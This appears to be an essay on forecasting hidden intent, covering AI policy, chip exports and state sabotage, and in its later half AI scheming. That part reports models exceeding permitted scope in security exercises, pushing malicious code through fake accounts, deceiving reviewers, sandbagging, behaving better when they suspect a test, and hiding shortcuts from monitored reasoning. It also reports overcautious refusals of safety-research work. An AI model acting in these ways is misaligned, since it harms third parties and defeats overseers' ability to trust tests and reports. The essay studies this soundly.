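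The details of what a company supports are more informative. In October, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic that was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have responded to criticism. If Anthropic's lobbyists now oppose a bill that overrides state law, that will be better evidence of the company's intent than the essay.

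The two motives also lead to different predictions if Anthropic falls behind. A company that wanted to protect its lead would lose interest in speed limits, while one that feared a disaster would still want them, though it might stop following them alone. Forecasters could ask now whether Anthropic will keep its 14-day wait in place for six months after a rival releases a clearly stronger model, and score the answers later.

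## Forecasting what governments will do about AI

When fewer people have to agree to a government's decision, a forecaster can learn less from procedure, and the forecast depends more on one leader's intent. A new law needs the agreement of hundreds of people, many of whom announce how they will vote, but a president can change the rules on chip exports with one decision, and a covert attack on a rival's data centres might never become public.

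### Bills before Congress

A bill in the US Congress normally has to clear a committee, pass the House and the Senate, and get the president's signature. If it had an independent 50 percent chance at each of these four stages, it would have about a 6 percent chance of becoming law. The stages are public, so a forecaster can see which ones a bill has left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

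In practice the stages are linked, because a president who backs a bill can bring much of the party along. Suppose a bill has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage if the president backs it and a 20 percent chance otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that the president will back it. Its overall chance of passing is about 7 percent, but this jumps to 66 percent as soon as the president endorses it. Even a forecast about legislation can therefore depend on one person's undisclosed choice. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

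By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican backer.

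The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill's loss of its main Republican sponsor was publicly visible while Republicans still controlled the House. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control the next one.

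Traders gave new AI laws low and falling odds.

| Law | Date of price | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety law by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | 26–28% |
| | 30 May 2026 | 13% |
| Law overriding state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | November 2025 | 38% |
| | March 2026 | 24% |
| Law on AI chip export licensing by the end of 2026 | May 2026 | 42% |
| | Three days later | 29% |

The safety-law prices come from Polymarket, as recorded by Orrery and by Miller (2026) in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. The play-money prices for overriding state rules come from the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027*.

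A price should fall as the deadline approaches and nothing passes. If the chance of a law had been spread evenly over time, 38 percent in November would have become about 29 percent by March, so the approaching deadline can explain much of the fall to 24 percent on Manifold. The safety-law price fell faster. By the same calculation, 27 percent in mid-April should have become about 23 percent at the end of May, but the price was 13 percent. People had traded only about $99,000 on that question, so a few traders could have moved the price.

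The market's definition of a safety law was also broad. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* shows that a law barring AI from certain uses, such as dealing with customers, would count. Such a law could pass without regulating frontier models, so the chance of a law like the SAFE AI Act was lower than the market price implied.

The chip-licensing price dropped even though Congress was making progress and one related bill had already passed the House. Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* attributes the fall to the Commerce Department, which had just withdrawn its own plan for licensing chips worldwide. Traders apparently thought the administration's attitude mattered more than committee votes.

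### Decisions the White House can make alone

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, State of AI, an annual review of the industry, predicted that the administration would use executive action against those laws, which it did within two months. The prediction was based on the view that the administration still wanted to override state laws and had lost only the means to do so.

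An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a sharp change. In October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the creation of a new White House body. That body has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have required independent audits, but it never became law. Someone who forecast only whether Congress would require audits could have been right and still not anticipated the White House body's instruction.

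### Reversals on chip exports

Policy on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China has been even less stable. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher describes the first three decisions in the table.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington halts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export limits |
| July 2025 | Washington lets sales resume |
| August 2025 | Washington announces a 15 percent fee on the sales |
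| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent surcharge |
| January 2026 | Beijing reportedly blocks the H200 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping licensed chips to China |

Washington made three major policy changes in 2025, in April, July and December. If such changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 22 percent in any month and 53 percent in any quarter. This base rate might help a company decide how much stock to hold, but it does not show the direction of the next change.

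Some evidence about the direction of policy was public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied at the White House before the July reversal. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Trump discussed the H200 with advisers for weeks before announcing his decision on social media. The August fee was probably a better clue, because a government that considered the chips an unacceptable danger would be unlikely to sell permission to export them. But it might have sold permission for the weaker H20 and still refused the H200. In August, less than four months before Trump approved the H200, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia itself had warned investors it might be unable to make a competitive product for China that Washington would approve.

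An export licence also does not guarantee a delivery, since Beijing has to allow the purchase and Nvidia has to ship the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the US approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested. Yet in May Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that sales later reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping. That same week, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, so a forecaster who followed only US policy could easily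 have missed the halt.

The available forecasts give little evidence about whether anyone foresaw the reversals. In Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end*, traders gave a ban a 20 percent chance, but Nvidia had already announced the July reversal. Octagon AI recorded a market price of 80 percent for H200 deliveries to China before 2027, but Washington had already approved them. In will_aldred's (2024) *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, forecasters gave a restriction before 2025 a 1 percent chance. They were right, but they only had to predict that nothing would change.

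One Polymarket question asked whether Trump would announce relief for China from AI export restrictions by 22 May 2026. The price was 10 cents a few days before the deadline, but Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China* also shows hourly swings of more than 60 points, which probably reflect a lack of traders more than news.

### Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

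In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those failed. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to act before a rival completes its project rather than to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

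A state considering sabotage of a rival's AI project would want to know how close the project was to success and whether the rival would use the result against others. The state running the project would want to know how far it could go before its rivals acted, and whether they were bluffing. Each has reasons to withhold what the other wants to know. The developer may hide its progress to avoid an attack, and a saboteur that proved it could get into the developer's networks would help the developer shut it out.

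Critics object that AI progress has no obvious threshold, so the two sides may disagree about when one has been crossed. Sabotage might cause only a short delay if the developer's chips and copies of its models were spread across many sites. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start a wider war.

Others doubt that AI would give any country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such a country would have to limit the harm from its rivals' retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be technically very demanding. They also note that estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

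Forecasters have no good base rate for such an attack. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither target had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both do. Covert sabotage might never enter the record, because a fire in a data centre can look like an accident.

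Forecasters may also lose the market prices that sometimes reveal inside knowledge of military plans. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* that in November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar prediction markets on war and US military operations.

AI systems could make intent harder to read during a crisis. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a deadly error by an AI-directed system than of one by a person. They may want to punish a rival for letting a machine make the decision, even if no leader intended the harm.

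### Can a state prove that it would hold back?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They call this a strategy of restraint.

One obstacle is the power-shift problem. A sacrifice that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Good behaviour under today's constraints is also weak evidence of what a country would do without them. A government that breaks a promise now may face angry voters and retaliation from other states. Once it is dominant, other states may be unable to retaliate, and its voters may approve of the broken promise.

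Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why spending money up front would not reassure a rival. In the model, a restrained government gains nothing from dominating others, while an aggressive one gains a lot. The rival will start a preventive war unless something reassures it. Suppose the war would reduce each side's payoff by 20 and dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. The table shows the American government's payoffs if it can avoid the war by giving up an amount m.

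| | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | −20 | −20 |
| Gives up m and avoids war | −m | 100 − m |
| Most it would give up | 20 | 120 |

Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one first, so forecasters cannot use such sacrifices to tell the two apart.

If the penalty instead applies only when the government breaks its promise, a penalty above 100 makes even an aggressive government better off holding back. Both types then make the promise and keep it. The rival learns nothing about American intent but can still rely on the promise.

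Such a penalty would be hard to arrange. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, keeping many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But losing them might matter little to a dominant country, which might also be able to take them back by force.

The other obstacle is the type-shift problem, which is that a government's aims can change before it has the advantage. An election may bring in a more aggressive leader, or the prospect of dominance may tempt the current one. Let p be the probability that a restrained government has become aggressive by then, V the rival's loss if that government dominates it, and c the rival's loss from a preventive war. Waiting costs the rival pV on average, so it will hold off only if

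pV ≤ c, or p ≤ c ÷ V

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival will tolerate up to a 20 percent probability of a change. With a 5 percent chance of a change each year, the probability is 18.5 percent after four years and 22.6 percent after five. A rival that expected the United States to gain the advantage in five years would therefore attack, even if it was certain that the present government was restrained. If the rival would lose 400 by being dominated, the limit would be only 5 percent. Washington changed its chip policy three times in 2025, so Chinese leaders might hesitate to rely on any American policy lasting five years.

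The calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would use its advantage. If the penalty were large enough to deter even an aggressive government, it would not matter whether the government turned aggressive. The problem is therefore most serious when the penalty is too small to deter one, or when a later leader might value dominance more than anyone had allowed for.

A rival's doubts about whether AI will give the United States a decisive advantage make reassurance easier. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it can accept a 40 percent chance that the US government would abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint more feasible in practice than in the hardest version of their model. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until then.

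Another option is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. For example, developers might build AI systems that cannot design new weapons or that reliably refuse to. Engineers might also design weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. A forecaster could then ask what the United States is able to do instead of what its leaders want.

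These guarantees would be difficult to provide and check. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that others could use for weapons. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret systems, which might require tracking large numbers of chips across the country.

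### What Chinese leaders want from advanced AI

Public evidence about Chinese leaders' aims for AI is limited. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Some analysts conclude that Beijing cares more about using AI widely than about being first to superintelligence. Others point out that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek say they aim to build human-level general AI. A government that had secretly decided to race for superintelligence might publish the same plan, so the plan is weak evidence against a race.

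Beijing's reported block on the H200 is ambiguous too. A government racing towards superintelligence would presumably want the best chips it could get. But if it expected Washington to cut off supplies again, it might refuse the chips so that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A government that only wanted to build up its chip industry would do the same.

Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study of Chinese military researchers, who consistently treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders share this view, they may interpret a company's decision to speed up as a decision by Washington. But the researchers were writing about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the leadership may not share their views.

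A step that would make little sense outside a race would be clearer evidence of one. An example is taking scarce chips from many companies for one secret state project. Export records would not reveal such a transfer, because they show how many chips Washington approved for each buyer but not who ended up using them.

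## Forecasting what an AI system may be concealing

An AI system is scheming if it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Forecasting what such a system will do resembles forecasting a surprise attack, because in both cases the actor has a reason to look harmless until it acts. The main differences are that it is less clear what a model's "intent" is, and that developers can run experiments on a model that no intelligence service can run on a foreign leader.

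### What "intent" could mean for a model

Training might build a stable aim into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the aim is present in every conversation. The model might instead form a plan during one task and lose it when the task ends. Or it might be disposed to behave badly only in certain conditions, such as when it cannot finish a task by permitted means.

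A model's stable aim is a secret in the intelligence analyst's sense, because it already exists and an auditor could in principle find it. A plan the model has not yet formed is closer to a mystery. In one 2026 incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, while trying to complete a security exercise. Anthropic places the decision between the 60th and 69th of the model's 1,881 actions. An auditor who stopped the model at its tenth action might have found no trace of the plan.

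Forecasting from a disposition requires knowing how often the condition that triggers it arises and what the model then does. If a model breaks the rules in 20 percent of impossible tasks and in no others, and one task in 1,000 is impossible, it will break them once in 5,000 tasks on average. A customer who gives it mostly impossible tasks will see rule-breaking far more often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a test for one such disposition. It starts a model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research, with the earlier reasoning and actions already written, and checks whether the model continues.

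### Why a clean test record proves little

A well-behaved model will pass a safety test, and so will a schemer that recognises the test, so a pass doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is 10 percent likely to be a schemer, and it then passes 1,000 tests that a well-behaved model would always pass. If a schemer fails one test in 1,000 on average, it has about a 37 percent chance of passing them all, and the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If a schemer recognises every test, the estimate should stay at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

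A perfect test record could even be a sign of scheming, because a schemer has a special reason to avoid the mistakes that honest models make. If honest models fail 2 percent of tests and schemers fail 0.1 percent, a run of 100 passes raises the forecast probability of scheming from 10 to 43 percent. But a developer may have trained the mistakes away, so this argument works only if the forecaster knows how often an honest model with the same training would fail.

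Forecasters also have no base rate for systems more capable than any that exist. Current models are a mixed reference class. Most may have had nothing to hide, some may have been too weak to hide anything, and any that schemed successfully would count as honest in the record. Researchers can train models to conceal something and then see how often auditors notice. That measures the auditors' skill, but it doesn't show how often concealment arises without anyone intending it.

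Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work. If a model completes 300 independent tasks without sabotage, one can be 95 percent confident that its sabotage rate on such tasks is below about 1 percent. Refused tasks don't count toward the 300, and the 1 percent limit applies outside the evaluation only if the model behaves the same way there.

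### Arguments for and against expecting scheming

Without a base rate, forecasters have relied on arguments about how training works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most detailed treatment in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that ordinary training methods would produce schemers when applied to goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer would have to understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current task, and conclude that scoring well now will help it gain the power to achieve that goal later.

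Carlsmith's main argument for expecting scheming is that a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to scheme. A model with the goal of proving theorems for a thousand years would have reason to please its trainers, and so would one with the goal of filling the world with copies of itself. Training rewards good results whatever the motive, so it might produce such a goal by chance and then reinforce it. It might also push a model towards such a goal because that is an easy way to raise the model's score.

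Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt this. Scheming may be a poor way to gain power, since further training might change the model's goal even if it behaves well. A schemer must first work out why it should comply, and this extra reasoning could lower its score compared with a model that simply wants to do the task. Developers may be able to strengthen these pressures against scheming.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that far more functions fit a network's training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Someone counting functions would therefore expect networks to fail on new data, but they usually do well. Counting possible goals is similarly little help in predicting which goal training will produce. They also doubted that a model has an inner goal distinct from its patterns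 of behaviour, and if it doesn't, it may have nothing to hide.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats all goals as equally likely. Carlsmith argues more loosely that many goals would lead to scheming and nobody knows well how training selects among them, so one should not be confident that it will avoid them all. A network's success on new examples that resemble its training examples also doesn't show what it will do when it first has a real chance to gain power. The sceptics have weakened a reason for a high estimate but haven't shown that the estimate should be low, and Carlsmith's 25 percent is still one careful person's judgment.

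Evidence since 2023 bears on two of the three conditions. Models now often recognise that they are being tested, which is close to understanding that they are in training. On long-term aims, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it assessed in September 2026. This is some evidence against scheming, but only to the extent that a schemer would have shown its goals during a security exercise.

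### Rerunning the decision

Developers can rerun a model many times from the same point and count how often it makes a given decision, which is impossible with a leader such as Putin in February 2022. In another of the 2026 incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model had already broken into outsiders' systems during an exercise when it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. Someone who saw only the original run would probably have thought the model more careful than it was.

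If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43 percent of the time. But it might never stop if the cause that kept it going the first time persisted. Anthropic could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

Researchers can also test the effect of changing one piece of evidence. The model never backed off when they made the company look fictitious, and always did when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real. Analysts of foreign governments have to guess such effects from a few crises. The experiments are limited, however, because a rerun starts in the middle of an attack and an edited record may be unusual input for the model.

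### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

Developers can examine a model's internals as well as question it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated graders used in training. The model learned from invented documents about 52 such flaws, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to hide its objective. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done.

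Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used tools that identify concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure may be due to the team as much as to the access. Planting the objective had also left documents in the training data for auditors to find, whereas an aim that arose by accident might leave nothing so explicit.

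Auditors did worse in a later exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether they could detect models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed deliberately, and another team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably identify them. Further training was the most useful approach. Training on even a single correct demonstration brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

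These results suggest that access to a model's weights and training data makes a hidden aim easier to find, at least when the people who hid it had not prepared for the auditors' methods. They don't show how often auditors would detect scheming that arose naturally. In 2026, auditors were still missing problems that nobody had hidden. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 did not reveal how severe the model's misbehaviour could be, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

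### Extrapolating from behaviour too rare to see

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to predict behaviour that never appears in the tests. For each test query, researchers estimate the probability p that the model will respond in the unwanted way, which can be far too small to notice from a few responses. They convert it to a score:

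ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. Researchers fit the line to the riskiest test queries and extend it to higher scores. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Queries | Probability of bad behaviour on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
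| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by two-thirds, where p is the highest probability that any single query produces the behaviour. A developer who sent 1,000 queries and read one response to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but should expect a million queries to include one that produces the behaviour about once in 15 attempts.

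The method worked for forecasts covering up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests. A rival method that assumed a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated how risky the worst queries were, so its forecasts of how many queries would be dangerous were much too low. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that, in small models, searching for inputs that cause a rare output was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations, and both were better than random sampling.

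Extrapolation assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. This assumption fails if the model recognises tests, and it can also fail after an ordinary change of task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents of unauthorised access, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the same month Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of AISI's 43 runs. That rate, 21 percent, is nearly 5,000 times the earlier one.

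The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the larger set covered many models, AISI counted actions short of a successful break-in, and the conditions differed. AISI had deliberately left the internet on, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some of AISI's exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the solution out of bounds. In seven of ten runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route. A forecast of AISI's results based on the first figure would have used a base rate from mostly different situations.

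Even the count of past incidents depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first review missed a group of runs that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, selected 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In the exercises where these incidents occurred, the model's task was to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the worst of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project, which had no connection to the test. It then used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

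In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned copies of the model to the moment before it submitted the code, this time with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added as many as 16 signs that the developer was real and the internet connection was live. They let some copies carry on with the task and asked others directly whether an attack would do harm.

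After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

The researchers compared seven models, and six often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model's answers could be sincere and still be poor forecasts of its behaviour.

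Anthropic found a similar gap in the PyPI incident. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic added signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. With or without those signs, it went on to act outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs.

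### Recklessness or concealment

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

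A model can be reckless without scheming, so forecasters need to assess the evidence for each separately. In the PyPI incident, the evidence about Mythos 5 points mostly towards recklessness.

| Finding | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The model did not try to hide evidence of its actions | Recklessness |
| It pursued no aim beyond the exercise | Recklessness |
| It never used the original route to PyPI after a plain statement that the server was real | Recklessness |
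| It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers described as private and 13% of others | Concealment, weakly |
| Internal signs contradicted 19% of its statements that the environment was simulated | Concealment, weakly |

A model that sincerely thought nobody could be harmed should give the same answer in private as elsewhere, so the difference between private and other answers matters. But the difference was small, and the researchers could only label a note private and didn't know whether the model believed the label. The internal signs come from a tool that translates a model's activity into sentences, which sometimes include made-up details. Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

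The model also contradicted itself. When it admitted that harm was possible and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7 percent. At least one of the contradictory answers must have been false, but this does not prove that the model had a hidden plan, because people without one also contradict themselves when they rationalise.

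In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived the people it was attacking in order to finish the task it had been given. When a reviewer spotted its malicious code, it called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add it again. Scheming would require it to hide an aim from the people who gave it the task. The distinction matters for a forecast because a reckless model is most dangerous when its task is hard, and a schemer when it expects to get away with something.

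A reckless model also responds to reminders. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. A scheming model might obey the same reminder because it showed that someone was watching. To distinguish recklessness from scheming, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and vary only whether the model thinks anyone will see what it does.

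### When the model suspects a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train models out of covert behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

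The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that removing it increased such behaviour, so the training probably achieved less than the headline figures suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it suspects nothing and 1 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects half its tests, it will misbehave in 10.5 percent of them. If a later version suspects 95 percent of its tests, it will misbehave in about 2 percent, even though both versions would misbehave 20 percent of the time with users when they don't suspect a test.

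The same doubt applies to the improvement in 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5 in the reconstructed incident, but its reasoning more often included the idea that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the difference. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. There is some evidence for this, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations could be partly right, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

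Suspicion that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. The model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, but it can excuse attacking targets it thinks are fake. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. In every harmful case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had first stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say what they would have done in a real one, although Mythos 5 had made the same claim when it was wrong.

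UK AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be trusted. In a different set of simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that the test is simulated. This seems right, since models have also said this about situations that were real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested deserves much less weight.

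### Written reasoning as evidence

Researchers mostly measure a model's suspicion by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A similar record of a leader's reasoning would be very valuable to intelligence services. But models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues examined runs in which models attacked and found that only 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

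Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

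The change affects how much a reader can conclude when a model's reasoning mentions no shortcut. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 percent of tasks. If it fails to mention 11.2 percent of them, there is a 3 percent chance that it took a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none. If it fails to mention 36.4 percent, the chance is 8 percent. A reader who knew only that mentions had become rarer might have concluded that the model had become more honest.

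Any kind of monitoring can miss a model whose reasoning is mistaken, incomplete or deliberately misleading. The risk grows if developers train against the signs they use to detect problems. If a developer penalised every mention of being tested, its models would soon rarely mention it, and the developer would no longer know how many had noticed.
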